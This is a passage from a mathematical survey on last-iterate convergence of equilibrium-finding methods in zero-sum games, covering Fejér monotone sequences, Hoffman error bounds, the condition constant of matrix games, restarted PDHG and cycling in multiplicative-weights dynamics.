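The correction is necessary even for $f = xy$. If the method starts at distance 1 with $z'_0 = z_0$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the first step is a plain GDA step because there is no earlier gradient to reuse. The squared distances are $1$, $1.01$, $1.0004$ and $0.9901$, so the distance rises before it falls. The corrected measure, which starts at $t = 1$, decreases from $1.0110$ to $1.0004$ and then to $0.9901$.

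From here the proof has the same shape as Korpelevich's. Summing the inequality bounds the total movement: the squares $\|z'_t - z_t\|^2$ and $\|z_{t+1} - z'_t\|^2$ have finite sums, so both lengths tend to zero. Since $\Phi_t(u)$ never grows, the strategies stay bounded and have a cluster point $\hat z$, that is, a limit of some subsequence $z_{t_k}$. The trial points $z'_{t_k}$ and the next points $z_{t_k+1}$ must converge to $\hat z$ too, because their distances from $z_{t_k}$ vanish. Taking limits on both sides of the update gives

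$$\hat z = \Pi_{\mathcal{Z}}(\hat z - \eta F(\hat z)).$$

The obtuse-angle property of the projection then gives $\langle F(\hat z), w - \hat z \rangle \ge 0$ for every $w$ in $\mathcal{Z}$, which is the condition for an equilibrium, so every cluster point is an equilibrium. Taking the limit requires a continuous update, and Orabona explains that this step fails at the boundary for entropy-based methods.

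So far the argument has shown only that the strategies approach the equilibrium set. The last step sets $u = \hat z$. Both terms of $\Phi_t(\hat z)$ tend to zero along the subsequence, and since $\Phi_t(\hat z)$ never increases, it tends to zero along the whole sequence. Hence $z_t$ converges to $\hat z$. This step needs the one-step inequality to hold for every equilibrium, because $\hat z$ is not known in advance.

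### Fejér monotone sequences

The property that carries these proofs has a name, after the Hungarian mathematician Lipót Fejér. A sequence $z_0, z_1, \dots$ is Fejér monotone with respect to $\mathcal{Z}^*$ if

$$\|z_{t+1} - z^*\| \le \|z_t - z^*\| \quad \text{for every } z^* \in \mathcal{Z}^* \text{ and every } t.$$

The definition also applies in continuous time, where gradient play without constraints has the property. The extragradient method with $\eta < 1/L$ has it too, and OGDA has it up to the correction term.

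It follows that the distance to the set never grows. If $p_t$ is the projection of $z_t$ onto $\mathcal{Z}^*$, then $\mathrm{dist}(z_{t+1}, \mathcal{Z}^*) \le \|z_{t+1} - p_t\| \le \|z_t - p_t\| = \mathrm{dist}(z_t, \mathcal{Z}^*)$. The converse is false. In the earlier case where $x_2$ swings between $-1$ and $1$ forever, the distance to the set can fall at every step, even though each swing moves the strategies away from the equilibrium they were just near.

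For a Fejér monotone sequence, convergence to the set implies convergence to a point. Suppose that $\mathrm{dist}(z_t, \mathcal{Z}^*) \to 0$. Apply the definition repeatedly to the equilibrium $p_t$. For every later time $s \ge t$,

$$\|z_s - p_t\| \le \|z_t - p_t\| = \mathrm{dist}(z_t, \mathcal{Z}^*).$$

So from time $t$ onwards the whole sequence stays in a ball around $p_t$ with radius $\mathrm{dist}(z_t, \mathcal{Z}^*)$. Any two later points are at most twice that radius apart. The radius tends to zero, so the sequence is a Cauchy sequence and converges to some $z_\infty$, which lies in $\mathcal{Z}^*$ because the set is closed. The limit lies in the ball as well, and the triangle inequality through $p_t$ gives

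$$\mathrm{dist}(z_t, \mathcal{Z}^*) \le \|z_t - z_\infty\| \le 2\,\mathrm{dist}(z_t, \mathcal{Z}^*).$$

The left-hand inequality holds because $z_\infty$ is in the set. Any rate for the distance to the set is therefore also a rate for the distance to the limit, up to a factor of two. For OGDA the radius of the ball is $\sqrt{\mathrm{dist}(z_t, \mathcal{Z}^*)^2 + \eta L\|z_t - z'_{t-1}\|^2}$, and the argument is otherwise the same.

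The factor of two is the best possible in general. Suppose the set is the half-line $(-\infty, 0]$ and a sequence starts at $1$, jumps to $-1$ and stays there. The sequence never moves further from any point of the set. Its starting point is at distance $1$ from the set and $2$ from the limit.

If the equilibria form a line, a plane or any other flat set without edges, the factor is one. Moving along a line in either direction would take the sequence away from equilibria far behind it, so a Fejér monotone sequence can't move along it and can converge only to the projection of its starting point onto the line. In the example with the constraint $x_1 = x_2$, the equilibria are the multiples of $(1, 1, -2, 0)$, so the limit is the projection of $(1, -2, 4, 8)$ onto that line, which is $-\tfrac{9}{6}(1, 1, -2, 0) = (-1.5, -1.5, 3, 0)$.

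### No rate

None of the general proofs gives an estimate of how long convergence takes. The bound on total movement does contain some information. For the extragradient method, at least one of the first $T$ trial steps satisfies

$$\|z_t - \bar z_t\|^2 \le \frac{\|z_0 - z^*\|^2}{(1 - \eta^2L^2)\,T}.$$

But a short step does not guarantee that an equilibrium is near. The proofs use the short steps to show that a convergent subsequence of the iterates has an equilibrium as its limit. Such a subsequence must exist because the iterates stay in a bounded region, but it may take arbitrarily long to get close to its limit.

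No single convergence rate for the distance holds for all smooth convex-concave functions. Take $f(x, y) = x^{12}/12 - y^2/2$ with both variables between $-1$ and $1$, whose only equilibrium is the origin. Starting from $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, gradient play follows $\dot x = -x^{11}$, so $x^{-10} = 1 + 10t$, and the distance reaches $0.1$ only after about a billion units of time. With $x^2/2$ in place of $x^{12}/12$, it takes about $2.3$ units. Higher even powers make convergence slower, although Korpelevich's and Popov's theorems apply to all of them.

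Korpelevich did obtain a rate for linear programmes and matrix games that have exactly one equilibrium. After finitely many steps, the variables that are zero at the equilibrium become zero and stay there. The others then follow the unconstrained method, and with $\eta = 1/(\sqrt2\,\|A\|)$ each step multiplies the squared distance by at most

$$1 - \frac{1}{4\,\|A\|^2\,\|B^{-1}\|^2},$$

where $A$ is the payoff matrix, $B$ is the part of it that belongs to the non-zero variables, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The proof puts no bound on the number of steps before this phase begins. It also needs the equilibrium to be unique, since otherwise $B$ may have no inverse, an assumption that Wei and colleagues removed for OGDA in 2020.

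## Error bounds between distance and payoff gap, 1952 to 2024

Turning Korpelevich's or Popov's proof into a convergence rate requires knowing that strategies with a small error are close to an equilibrium. An error bound is an inequality that guarantees this by limiting the distance to the solution set to at most a constant times some measure of error. For matrix games, a 1952 theorem about linear inequalities supplies such a bound, with the duality gap as the error.

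### From distance to gap, and back

A small distance always gives a small gap when payoffs have bounded slopes. Take a matrix game with payoff $x^\top A y$ and let $(x^*, y^*)$ be the projection of $z = (x, y)$ onto $\mathcal{Z}^*$. Replacing $x$ by $x^*$ changes the payoff of each of the maximiser's actions by at most $\|A\|\,\|x - x^*\|$, and replacing $y$ by $y^*$ changes the minimiser's by at most $\|A\|\,\|y - y^*\|$. The gap is zero at the projection, so

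$$\mathrm{Gap}(z) \le \|A\|\big(\|x - x^*\| + \|y - y^*\|\big) \le \sqrt2\,\|A\|\,\mathrm{dist}(z, \mathcal{Z}^*).$$

The converse can fail. For $f(x, y) = x^{12}/12 - y^2/2$, the slow example from the previous section, the gap is $x^{12}/12 + y^2/2$. At $(0.1, 0)$ the distance to the equilibrium is $0.1$, but the gap is about $8 \times 10^{-14}$. The payoff is so flat near the origin that the ratio of distance to gap grows without limit there, so no constant multiple of the gap bounds the distance. This cannot happen in matrix games, because their gap is made of finitely many linear pieces.

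### Hoffman's bound

The mathematician Alan Hoffman proved in 1952 that a point which nearly satisfies a system of linear inequalities is near a point which satisfies all of them. Leventhal and Lewis (2018), in *Randomized Methods for Linear Constraints*, state the theorem for a system $Mz \le b$ with a non-empty solution set $S$. There is a constant $H$ such that

$$\mathrm{dist}(z, S) \le H\,\|(Mz - b)_+\| \quad \text{for every } z,$$

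where the subscript $+$ replaces negative entries by zero, so the right-hand side measures only violations. The constant depends on $M$ but not on $b$.

The proof is short. Let $p$ be the projection of $z$ onto $S$. The vector $z - p$ is a combination $\sum_i v_i a_i$, with weights $v_i \ge 0$, of rows $a_i$ whose inequalities hold with equality at $p$, and one can choose these rows to be linearly independent. Since $a_i \cdot p = b_i$ for each of them,

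$$\|z - p\|^2 = \sum_i v_i\,(a_i \cdot z - b_i) \le \|v\|\,\|(Mz - b)_+\|.$$

Independent rows cannot cancel, so $\|v\|$ is at most a constant times $\|\sum_i v_i a_i\| = \|z - p\|$. Dividing by $\|z - p\|$ gives the theorem. A matrix has only finitely many sets of independent rows, so the largest of their constants works for all $z$. *Testing the Solvability of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (2025), which takes the formula from a 2019 paper on Hoffman constants, writes this largest value as

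$$H(M) = \max_{J}\ \frac{1}{\min_{v \ge 0,\ \|v\| = 1} \|M_J^\top v\|},$$

where $J$ runs over the sets of independent rows and $M_J$ contains those rows. The same paper adds that no smaller constant works for all $b$, although a smaller one may work for a particular $b$.

The Hoffman constant is large when the boundaries of two constraints are nearly parallel. For small positive $\gamma$, the inequalities $u_2 \le 0$ and $\gamma u_1 - u_2 \le 0$ describe a thin wedge that opens to the left from the origin. The point $(1, \gamma/2)$ violates each inequality by $\gamma/2$, but its nearest point in the wedge is the origin, at a distance of about $1$. The ratio of this distance to the Euclidean norm of the two violations is about $\sqrt2/\gamma$, or $141$ for $\gamma = 0.01$, which is approximately the Hoffman constant of the system.

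If the strict inequalities $Mz < 0$ have a solution, then $1/H(M)$ is the size of the smallest change to $M$ that leaves them without one. In this example, a change of size $\gamma/\sqrt2$ makes the two boundaries parallel, and the open wedge disappears.

### The bound for matrix games

The equilibria of a matrix game are the solutions of a linear system. If $v^*$ is the value of the game, a pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium exactly when

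$$(A^\top x)_j \le v^* \ \text{ for every column } j, \qquad (Ay)_i \ge v^* \ \text{ for every row } i.$$

Write $g$ for the largest violation of the first kind, $\max_j (A^\top x)_j - v^*$, and $h$ for the largest of the second, $v^* - \min_i (Ay)_i$. Neither is negative, and their sum is the gap. With $n$ rows and $m$ columns, the vector of all violations has length at most $\sqrt{m g^2 + n h^2}$, which is at most $\sqrt{\max(n, m)}$ times the gap. Hoffman's theorem therefore gives a finite constant $\kappa$ with

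$$\mathrm{dist}(z, \mathcal{Z}^*) \le \kappa\,\mathrm{Gap}(z) \quad \text{for all pairs of strategies } z.$$

Let $\kappa(A)$ be the smallest such constant. In any one game, distance and gap bound each other, so if one shrinks exponentially, the other does so at the same rate.

Mordukhovich, Peña and Roshchina (2010), in *Applying Metric Regularity to Compute a Condition Measure of a Smoothing Algorithm*, find an exact expression for $\kappa(A)$. They show that $1/\kappa(A)$ is the smallest value, over all strategy pairs outside $\mathcal{Z}^*$, of the steepest rate at which the gap can fall as the players move. One direction follows because, if the players can always reduce the gap by at least $s$ per unit of length, the gap reaches zero within a length of $\mathrm{Gap}/s$. The full formula involves only the players' best responses and the actions they play with probability zero. It helps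 to show what makes a game hard, but evaluating it may be as difficult as solving the game.

### Metric subregularity

For payoffs that are not linear, the usual error is the length of the operator $F$. Constraints require a small extension. Let $T(z)$ be the set of vectors $F(z) + w$, where $w$ is zero or points straight out of $\mathcal{Z}$ at $z$ (formally, $\langle w, z' - z \rangle \le 0$ for all $z'$ in $\mathcal{Z}$). Then $z$ is an equilibrium exactly when $T(z)$ contains $0$. Following the definition that Ouyang (2022), in *Linear Convergence of Generalized Proximal Point Algorithms for Monotone Inclusion Problems*, uses, $T$ is metrically subregular at an equilibrium $z^*$ if for some constant $c$ and all $z$ near $z^*$

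$$\mathrm{dist}(z, \mathcal{Z}^*) \le c\ \mathrm{dist}(0, T(z)).$$

Without constraints the right-hand side is $c\,\|F(z)\|$. Later proofs for OGDA use a variant of this condition written for saddle points.

The difference between metric subregularity and metric regularity matters when equilibria are not unique. Metric regularity, the stronger property, requires the same inequality for all targets near $0$ as well. For the unconstrained problem $f(x, y) = x_1 y$ with $x \in \mathbb{R}^2$ and $y \in \mathbb{R}$, the operator is $F(z) = (y, 0, -x_1)$. The length of $F(z)$ equals the distance from $z$ to $\mathcal{Z}^*$, so $F$ is subregular with $c = 1$. But $F$ is not regular, because its middle entry is always zero and $F(z) = (0, \varepsilon, 0)$ therefore has no solution for $\varepsilon \ne 0$.

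Subregularity turns a distance that never grows into one that shrinks by a fixed factor. The proximal point method without constraints has $z_t = z_{t+1} + \eta F(z_{t+1})$. Subtracting an equilibrium $z^*$ and squaring gives

$$\|z_{t+1} - z^*\|^2 \le \|z_t - z^*\|^2 - \eta^2\|F(z_{t+1})\|^2,$$

since monotonicity makes the cross term non-negative. Now let $z^*$ be the projection of $z_t$ and replace $\|F(z_{t+1})\|$ by its lower bound $\mathrm{dist}(z_{t+1}, \mathcal{Z}^*)/c$. The result is

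$$\mathrm{dist}(z_{t+1}, \mathcal{Z}^*)^2 \le \frac{1}{1 + \eta^2/c^2}\ \mathrm{dist}(z_t, \mathcal{Z}^*)^2,$$

valid wherever the error bound holds. For $f = xy$ the constant $c$ is $1$, and the factor is exactly the one found earlier.

### Linear rates for extragradient, 1995

Korpelevich's inequality subtracts the squared length of the trial step, $\|z_t - \bar z_t\|^2$, instead of $\|F\|^2$. So extragradient needs an error bound of the form $\mathrm{dist}(z_t, \mathcal{Z}^*) \le c\,\|z_t - \bar z_t\|$. With it, the same substitution gives

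$$\mathrm{dist}(z_{t+1}, \mathcal{Z}^*)^2 \le \Big(1 - \frac{1 - \eta^2 L^2}{c^2}\Big)\,\mathrm{dist}(z_t, \mathcal{Z}^*)^2.$$

Paul Tseng pioneered this use of error bounds for variational inequalities in 1995. Applegate, Hinder and colleagues report in *Faster First-Order Primal-Dual Methods for Linear Programming using Restarts and Sharpness* (2021) that Tseng proved linear convergence for the proximal point and extragradient methods under conditions that strongly convex-strongly concave problems satisfy. Anagnostides and Sandholm, in *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games* (2024), credit the same work with showing that variational inequalities with a linear operator, which include all matrix games, have an error bound.

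For matrix games one can derive the constant from $\kappa(A)$. The gap is the largest value of $\langle F(z), z - w \rangle$ over $w$ in $\mathcal{Z}$. Split $z - w$ into $z - \bar z$ and $\bar z - w$. The first part contributes at most $\|F(z)\|\,\|z - \bar z\|$. For the second, the obtuse angle at the projection gives $\eta\langle F(z), \bar z - w \rangle \le \langle z - \bar z, \bar z - w \rangle$. Two pairs of mixed strategies are at most $2$ apart and $\|F(z)\| \le \sqrt2\,\|A\|$, so

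$$\mathrm{dist}(z, \mathcal{Z}^*) \le \kappa(A)\,\mathrm{Gap}(z) \le \kappa(A)\Big(\sqrt2\,\|A\| + \frac{2}{\eta}\Big)\|z - \bar z\|.$$

With step size $\eta = 1/(\sqrt2\,\|A\|)$, each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium set by at most $1 - 1/(36\,\kappa(A)^2\|A\|^2)$. This bound holds from the first step for any equilibrium set, whereas Korpelevich's own linear rate required a unique equilibrium and began only after an unknown number of steps. However, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grows with the square of $\kappa(A)\|A\|$.

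### The lemma of Gilpin, Peña and Sandholm

Gilpin, Peña and Sandholm (2012), in *First-order algorithm with O(ln(1/ε)) convergence for ε-equilibrium in two-person zero-sum games*, bounded the distance to the equilibrium set by a constant times the first power of the payoff gap. They had presented their algorithm in short form at a conference in 2008. It builds on a smoothing method by Yurii Nesterov, which replaces the gap with a smooth approximation and minimises that with accelerated gradient steps. Nesterov's method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ steps to bring the gap down to $\varepsilon$.

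The improvement comes from running the method in rounds, each with a lower target than the last and each starting where the previous one ended. A round that starts at $z_0$ and aims for a gap of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of steps proportional to $\|A\|\,\mathrm{dist}(z_0, \mathcal{Z}^*)/\varepsilon$. Their lemma is the error bound $\mathrm{dist} \le \kappa(A)\,\mathrm{Gap}$. If the target is half the starting gap, the round therefore takes a number of steps proportional to $\|A\|\,\kappa(A)$, however small the gap already is. The number of halvings is logarithmic in $1/\varepsilon$, so the total is

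$$O\big(\|A\|\,\kappa(A)\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)\big).$$

In experiments on matrix and sequential games, the speed-up over earlier first-order methods increased with the required accuracy. But as Mordukhovich and colleagues point out, the 2008 proof showed only that $\kappa(A)$ is finite and gave no estimate of its size.

### A two-by-two game with a large constant

A game with two actions per player is enough to make $\kappa(A)$ as large as one likes. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, use it to prove that OMWU can be slow. The minimiser picks a row of

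$$A_\delta = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 + \delta & \tfrac12 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the maximiser a column. For $0 < \delta < 1/2$ the only equilibrium is

$$x^* = \Big(\frac{1}{1+\delta},\ \frac{\delta}{1+\delta}\Big), \qquad y^* = \Big(\frac{1}{2(1+\delta)},\ \frac{1 + 2\delta}{2(1+\delta)}\Big).$$

Suppose the minimiser always plays the first row and the maximiser always plays the second column, so $x = (1, 0)$, $y = (0, 1)$ and the payoff is $1/2$. The maximiser could gain $\delta$ by switching columns. The minimiser would lose by switching rows, since the payoff would rise to $1$. The gap is therefore $\delta$. For $\delta = 0.01$ the equilibrium is about $x^* = (0.990, 0.010)$ and $y^* = (0.495, 0.505)$. The minimiser's strategy is $0.014$ away from its equilibrium strategy but the maximiser's is $0.700$ away, so the total distance is about $0.70$.

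At $\delta = 0$ both payoffs in the first row are $1/2$. The strategy $x = (1, 0)$ is then in equilibrium with any $y = (q, 1 - q)$ that has $q \le 1/2$, because the minimiser cannot lower the expected payoff below $1/2$ by switching to the second row. The equilibrium set has widened from a point to a segment of length about $0.71$, and the pair above is one of its ends. For slightly negative $\delta$ the second column is better for the maximiser against both rows, so that end becomes the only equilibrium.

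| $\delta$ | Equilibrium $y^*$ | Gap at $x = (1,0)$, $y = (0,1)$ | Distance to $\mathcal{Z}^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.01$ | $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $0$ | $(q, 1-q)$ for $0 \le q \le \tfrac12$ | 0 | 0 |
| $0.001$ | $(0.4995, 0.5005)$ | 0.001 | 0.706 |
| $0.01$ | $(0.495, 0.505)$ | 0.01 | 0.700 |
| $0.1$ | $(0.455, 0.545)$ | 0.1 | 0.656 |

If one payoff rises from $0.499$ to $0.501$, the same strategies go from being the exact equilibrium to being $0.7$ away from it, while their gap rises by only $0.001$. In general, changing every payoff by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the gap of any strategy pair by at most $2\varepsilon$, but the change in distance has no such bound. The gap is therefore the more reliable measure when the payoffs are known only approximately.

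Near the equilibrium of this game, the gap rises at four different rates, depending on which player deviates and in which direction. It rises most slowly when the maximiser plays the first column too rarely, growing by only $\delta$ per unit of missing probability. The constant is therefore exactly $\kappa(A_\delta) = \sqrt2/\delta$, or about $141$ at $\delta = 0.01$. At $\delta = 0$, the slow direction runs along the equilibrium set and no longer affects the constant, which drops to $2\sqrt2$. A game with many equilibria can therefore have a small constant even when nearby games with a single equilibrium have very large ones.

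When the constant in the error bound is large, extragradient can take many steps to get close to the equilibrium set. Suppose it starts at $x = (1, 0)$, $y = (0, 1)$ with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$. The first column is better for the maximiser by only $\delta$, so each step raises its probability by $\eta\delta/2 = 0.0005$. The minimiser stays on the first row until that probability reaches $0.495$, which takes 990 steps. Meanwhile, the gap falls only from $0.01$ to about $0.005$, while the distance falls from $0.70$ to $0.014$. A smaller $\delta$ makes this take proportionally more steps, so no bound on the distance can depend only on the number of steps, the step size and the size of the game.

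### Random perturbations

Anagnostides and Sandholm give a second example, the $3 \times 3$ game with diagonal payoffs $\gamma$, $2\gamma$ and $1$ and zeros elsewhere. Its constant $\kappa(A)$ grows at least like $1/\gamma$ as $\gamma$ shrinks. Since $\gamma = 2^{-L}$ takes only about $L$ bits to write down, $\kappa(A)$ can be exponentially large in the length of the game's description. A bound of $\kappa(A)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ steps could then be worse than one of $1/\varepsilon$ at every practical accuracy.

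They use smoothed analysis to study whether such games are typical or fragile. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng invented this method to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice although its worst case is exponential. An adversary chooses any payoff matrix $\bar A$ with entries between $-1$ and $1$. Independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2 \le 1$ is then added to each entry, and the algorithm has to solve the resulting game. As $\sigma$ increases, the model moves from near the worst case towards a purely random game. Only the payoffs receive noise, so the result is still a matrix game.

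In the convention used here, the main theorem is that

$$\kappa(A) \le \mathrm{poly}(n, m, 1/\sigma)$$

with probability at least $1 - 1/\mathrm{poly}(nm)$, where $\mathrm{poly}$ stands for some polynomial. It follows that OGDA, extragradient and the method of Gilpin and colleagues need at most $\mathrm{poly}(n, m, 1/\sigma) \cdot \log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps for a gap of $\varepsilon$. It also follows that strategies with a gap of $\varepsilon$ are within $\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{poly}(n, m, 1/\sigma)$ of the equilibrium, which is unique with probability one. For OMWU their bound remains larger than any polynomial.

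The game $A_\delta$ shows why noise helps. When the two entries of its first row are close, $\kappa$ is about $\sqrt2$ divided by their difference. The noise in that difference has standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the probability that the two entries end up within $0.001$ of each other is below $0.6\%$, whatever values the adversary chose. The probability that $\kappa$ exceeds about $1{,}400$ is therefore also below $0.6\%$.

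For larger games the proof first bounds $\kappa(A)$ by three quantities. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest positive probability in the equilibrium, $\beta$ the smallest loss from switching to an unused action, and $\gamma$ a measure of how far the payoffs of the used actions are from being linearly dependent, each taken for whichever player has the smaller value. Up to constants and lower-order terms,

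$$\kappa(A) \lesssim \frac{\max_{ij}|A_{ij}|\ \min(n, m)^3}{\alpha^2\,\beta\,\gamma}.$$

A small $\beta$ makes it hard to tell which actions belong to the equilibrium, and a small $\gamma$ makes it hard to find the right probabilities for those actions. In $A_\delta$ the difficulty comes from a small $\alpha = \delta/(1 + \delta)$. The bound there is of order $1/\delta^2$, which is not tight but correctly reflects this difficulty.

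The second half of the proof shows that none of the three quantities is likely to be close to zero. This is hard because the noise also determines which actions the equilibrium uses, and there are too many possible sets of actions, exponentially many, for adding up their failure probabilities to give a useful bound. Following Spielman and Teng, the proof fixes one set at a time and changes variables so that the equilibrium itself becomes one of the random quantities. The density in the new variables cannot change abruptly near zero, so the three quantities are rarely tiny.

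Noise of this kind is a reasonable model when the payoffs are estimated from data, but it fits less well when the rules fix them exactly and create many ties, as in poker. Anagnostides and Sandholm give a deterministic result for such games. If every change to the payoff matrix of norm at most $r$ leaves the game non-degenerate, with an equilibrium that uses the same actions, then $\kappa(A)$ is at most polynomial in $n$, $m$ and $1/r$. This is the same reciprocal relation as for Hoffman's constant. The game $A_\delta$ does not meet Anagnostides and Sandholm's condition for any $r$ larger than $\delta$, since lowering one entry by $\delta$ already makes it degenerate.

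### Sharpness and restarts in linear programming

Solvers for linear programmes use error bounds to decide when to restart. Applegate and colleagues write the normalised gap, described earlier, as

$$\rho_r(z) = \frac1r \max_{\hat z \in \mathcal{Z},\ \|\hat z - z\| \le r} \big[f(x, \hat y) - f(\hat x, y)\big].$$

This quantity is zero only at a solution. They call a problem sharp if some constant $s > 0$ satisfies

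$$s\ \mathrm{dist}(z, \mathcal{Z}^*) \le \rho_r(z).$$

For an unconstrained bilinear $f$, $\rho_r(z)$ is $\|F(z)\|$, and $s$ is the smallest non-zero singular value of the payoff matrix. For a linear programme, Hoffman's bound gives $s = 1/(H\sqrt{1 + 4R^2})$ on a ball of radius $R$ around the origin, where $H$ is the Hoffman constant of the system of optimality conditions.

Restarts exploit a weakness of averaging. The average $\tilde z_t$ of the first $t$ iterates cancels oscillations, but its error falls only like $1/t$, because the early iterates stay in the average forever. That error is also proportional to the starting distance. For the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), which updates $x$ first and then lets $y$ respond to an extrapolated $x$,

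$$\mathrm{dist}(\tilde z_t, \mathcal{Z}^*) \le \frac{\rho_r(\tilde z_t)}{s} \le \frac{4}{s\,\eta\,t}\ \mathrm{dist}(z_0, \mathcal{Z}^*), \qquad r = \|\tilde z_t - z_0\|.$$

After $4/(s\eta\beta)$ steps, the average's distance to the equilibrium set is therefore at most $\beta < 1$ times the starting point's. If the method restarts from the average, the next run reduces the distance by the same factor. For PDHG the restart points are Fejér monotone, because no iterate in a run is further from any equilibrium than the run's starting point, and so neither is the average.

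On $f = xy$, extragradient with $\eta = 0.1$, started at distance $1$ from the equilibrium, takes about 62 steps to complete one turn around the origin. The last iterate is then at distance $0.73$, but the average of the trial points is at about $0.04$. Restarting from this average every 62 steps brings the distance to about $10^{-22}$ after 16 rounds (992 steps), whereas extragradient without restarts is still at $0.007$ after 1,000 steps.

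Since $s$ is usually unknown, the practical rule is to restart when $\rho_r$ has fallen to $\beta$ times its value at the last restart. Applegate and colleagues prove that every run after the first is no longer than it would be under the fixed schedule, and that $\beta = 1/e$ approximately minimises their bound. On bilinear problems, the number of steps PDHG needs without restarts is proportional to the square of a condition number (the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value). With restarts it is proportional to the condition number itself, and no method that only combines past gradients can do better in the worst case. Gilpin and colleagues obtained the same improvement for matrix games by lowering the target in rounds.

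Restarted PDHG has since become a standard tool. Xiong (2025), in *High-Probability Polynomial-Time Complexity of Restarted PDHG for Linear Programming*, lists Gurobi, COPT and Xpress among the commercial solvers that offer it alongside the simplex and interior-point methods. Its worst-case bounds are still exponentially poor, but Xiong shows that they are not typical for programmes with random data. With $m$ constraints, $n$ variables and $m$ not too close to $n$, the method first needs about $n^{2.5}m^{0.5}/p$ steps, up to logarithms, to identify which variables are non-zero at the optimum. It then needs on the order of $\sqrt{nm}/p \cdot \ln(1/\varepsilon)$ more to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$. Both bounds hold with probability at least $1 - p$. Xiong concedes that real programmes rarely look like random ones. Smoothed analysis is more demanding in this respect, since it lets an adversary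 choose the game before noise is added.

Newer solvers keep the restarts but change the iteration used between them. *H-PDLP* (2026) uses a Halpern iteration, which pulls every iterate back towards the starting point of the current run with a weight that shrinks over time. It is competitive with the other solvers in its benchmarks and falls short mostly at the strictest accuracies.

In large sequential games even the gap takes a lot of computation, because each evaluation requires a best-response pass through the whole game. In *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, Li and Huang (2026) found a way to track the gap with less computation in one variant of regret matching, an algorithm that gives each action a probability proportional to its accumulated regret. The variant, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, rescales the vector of regrets by its own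 length. Close to a unique equilibrium, the squared length grows each round by an amount within constant factors of the squared gap. In tests on two small games, monitoring this growth required 126 times fewer best-response passes on Kuhn poker and 64 times fewer on Leduc poker than computing the gap every round.

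## Cycling learners and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, 2017 to 2019

Korpelevich and Popov designed their methods to find equilibria, whereas most learning rules are designed only to do well against whatever the opponent plays. In the 2010s researchers began to train neural networks against one another with such rules, and the last iterate became a practical concern. Training a generative adversarial network ends with one generator, and self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself, ends with one policy. Averaging is impractical for these networks because averaging their weights generally does not average their strategies.

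The classical theory of such rules covers only the average. It rests on regret, the amount by which a player's average result falls short of what the best fixed strategy would have earned in hindsight. In a matrix game, with $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the average strategies over $T$ rounds, the two players' regrets add up to

$$\frac1T\Big[\sum_t f(x_t, y_t) - \min_x \sum_t f(x, y_t)\Big] + \frac1T\Big[\max_y \sum_t f(x_t, y) - \sum_t f(x_t, y_t)\Big] = \mathrm{Gap}(\bar x, \bar y).$$

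So if both regrets tend to zero, the average strategies approach the equilibrium set. The identity contains no information about $x_T$ and $y_T$ themselves.

### Multiplicative weights and its continuous limit

The best-known no-regret rule is the multiplicative weights update (MWU), also called Hedge. Each player multiplies the probability of every action by an exponential in that action's payoff and rescales the results to sum to one:

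$$x_{t+1,i} = \frac{x_{t,i}\, e^{-\eta (A y_t)_i}}{Z^x_t}, \qquad y_{t+1,j} = \frac{y_{t,j}\, e^{\eta (A^\top x_t)_j}}{Z^y_t},$$

where $Z^x_t$ and $Z^y_t$ are the sums of the numerators. As the step size shrinks, the rule becomes a differential equation,

$$\dot x_i = x_i\,\big[x^\top A y - (A y)_i\big], \qquad \dot y_j = y_j\,\big[(A^\top x)_j - x^\top A y\big].$$

Biologists call it the replicator dynamics, in which a type's share of a population grows at a rate equal to its advantage over the average.

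To see where this leads, take an equilibrium $z^* = (x^*, y^*)$ and measure the current strategies by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(z^*, z) = \sum_i x^*_i \ln\frac{x^*_i}{x_i} + \sum_j y^*_j \ln\frac{y^*_j}{y_j}.$$

It is non-negative, and zero only at $z = z^*$. Its time derivative is $-\sum_i x^*_i\, \dot x_i/x_i - \sum_j y^*_j\, \dot y_j/y_j$. Inserting the replicator equations, the two copies of $x^\top A y$ cancel and leave

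$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{KL}(z^*, z) = -\big[f(x, y^*) - f(x^*, y)\big] \le 0.$$

Half the squared distance changes at the same rate under unconstrained gradient play with a bilinear payoff.

Suppose the equilibrium is fully mixed, meaning it gives every action positive probability. Then all of a player's actions must earn the same payoff against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, or the player would shift weight to the better ones. Hence $f(x, y^*)$ and $f(x^*, y)$ both equal the value of the game for all $x$ and $y$, so the bracket is zero and the divergence never changes.

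This constant of motion is central to *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017). In matching pennies, it keeps $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ fixed, so the strategies move around a closed curve about $(1/2, 1/2)$. Larger games can have more complicated orbits, but Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that almost all of them are recurrent, meaning that they return arbitrarily close to their starting point infinitely often.

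The proof follows the accumulated payoff differences between actions instead of the probabilities. For matching pennies these are the log-odds $u = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ and $v = \ln\frac{y}{1-y}$, and they obey

$$\dot u = -2\tanh(v/2), \qquad \dot v = 2\tanh(u/2).$$

The payoffs of a player's actions depend only on the opponent, so neither player's variable appears on the right-hand side of its own equation. The flow therefore preserves volume, and a set of starting points with positive volume cannot shrink to a single point. The orbits are also bounded because the Kullback-Leibler divergence is constant. Henri Poincaré's 1890 recurrence theorem then implies that almost every orbit returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) shows that the dynamics are Hamiltonian, with total distance from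 the equilibrium as the energy.

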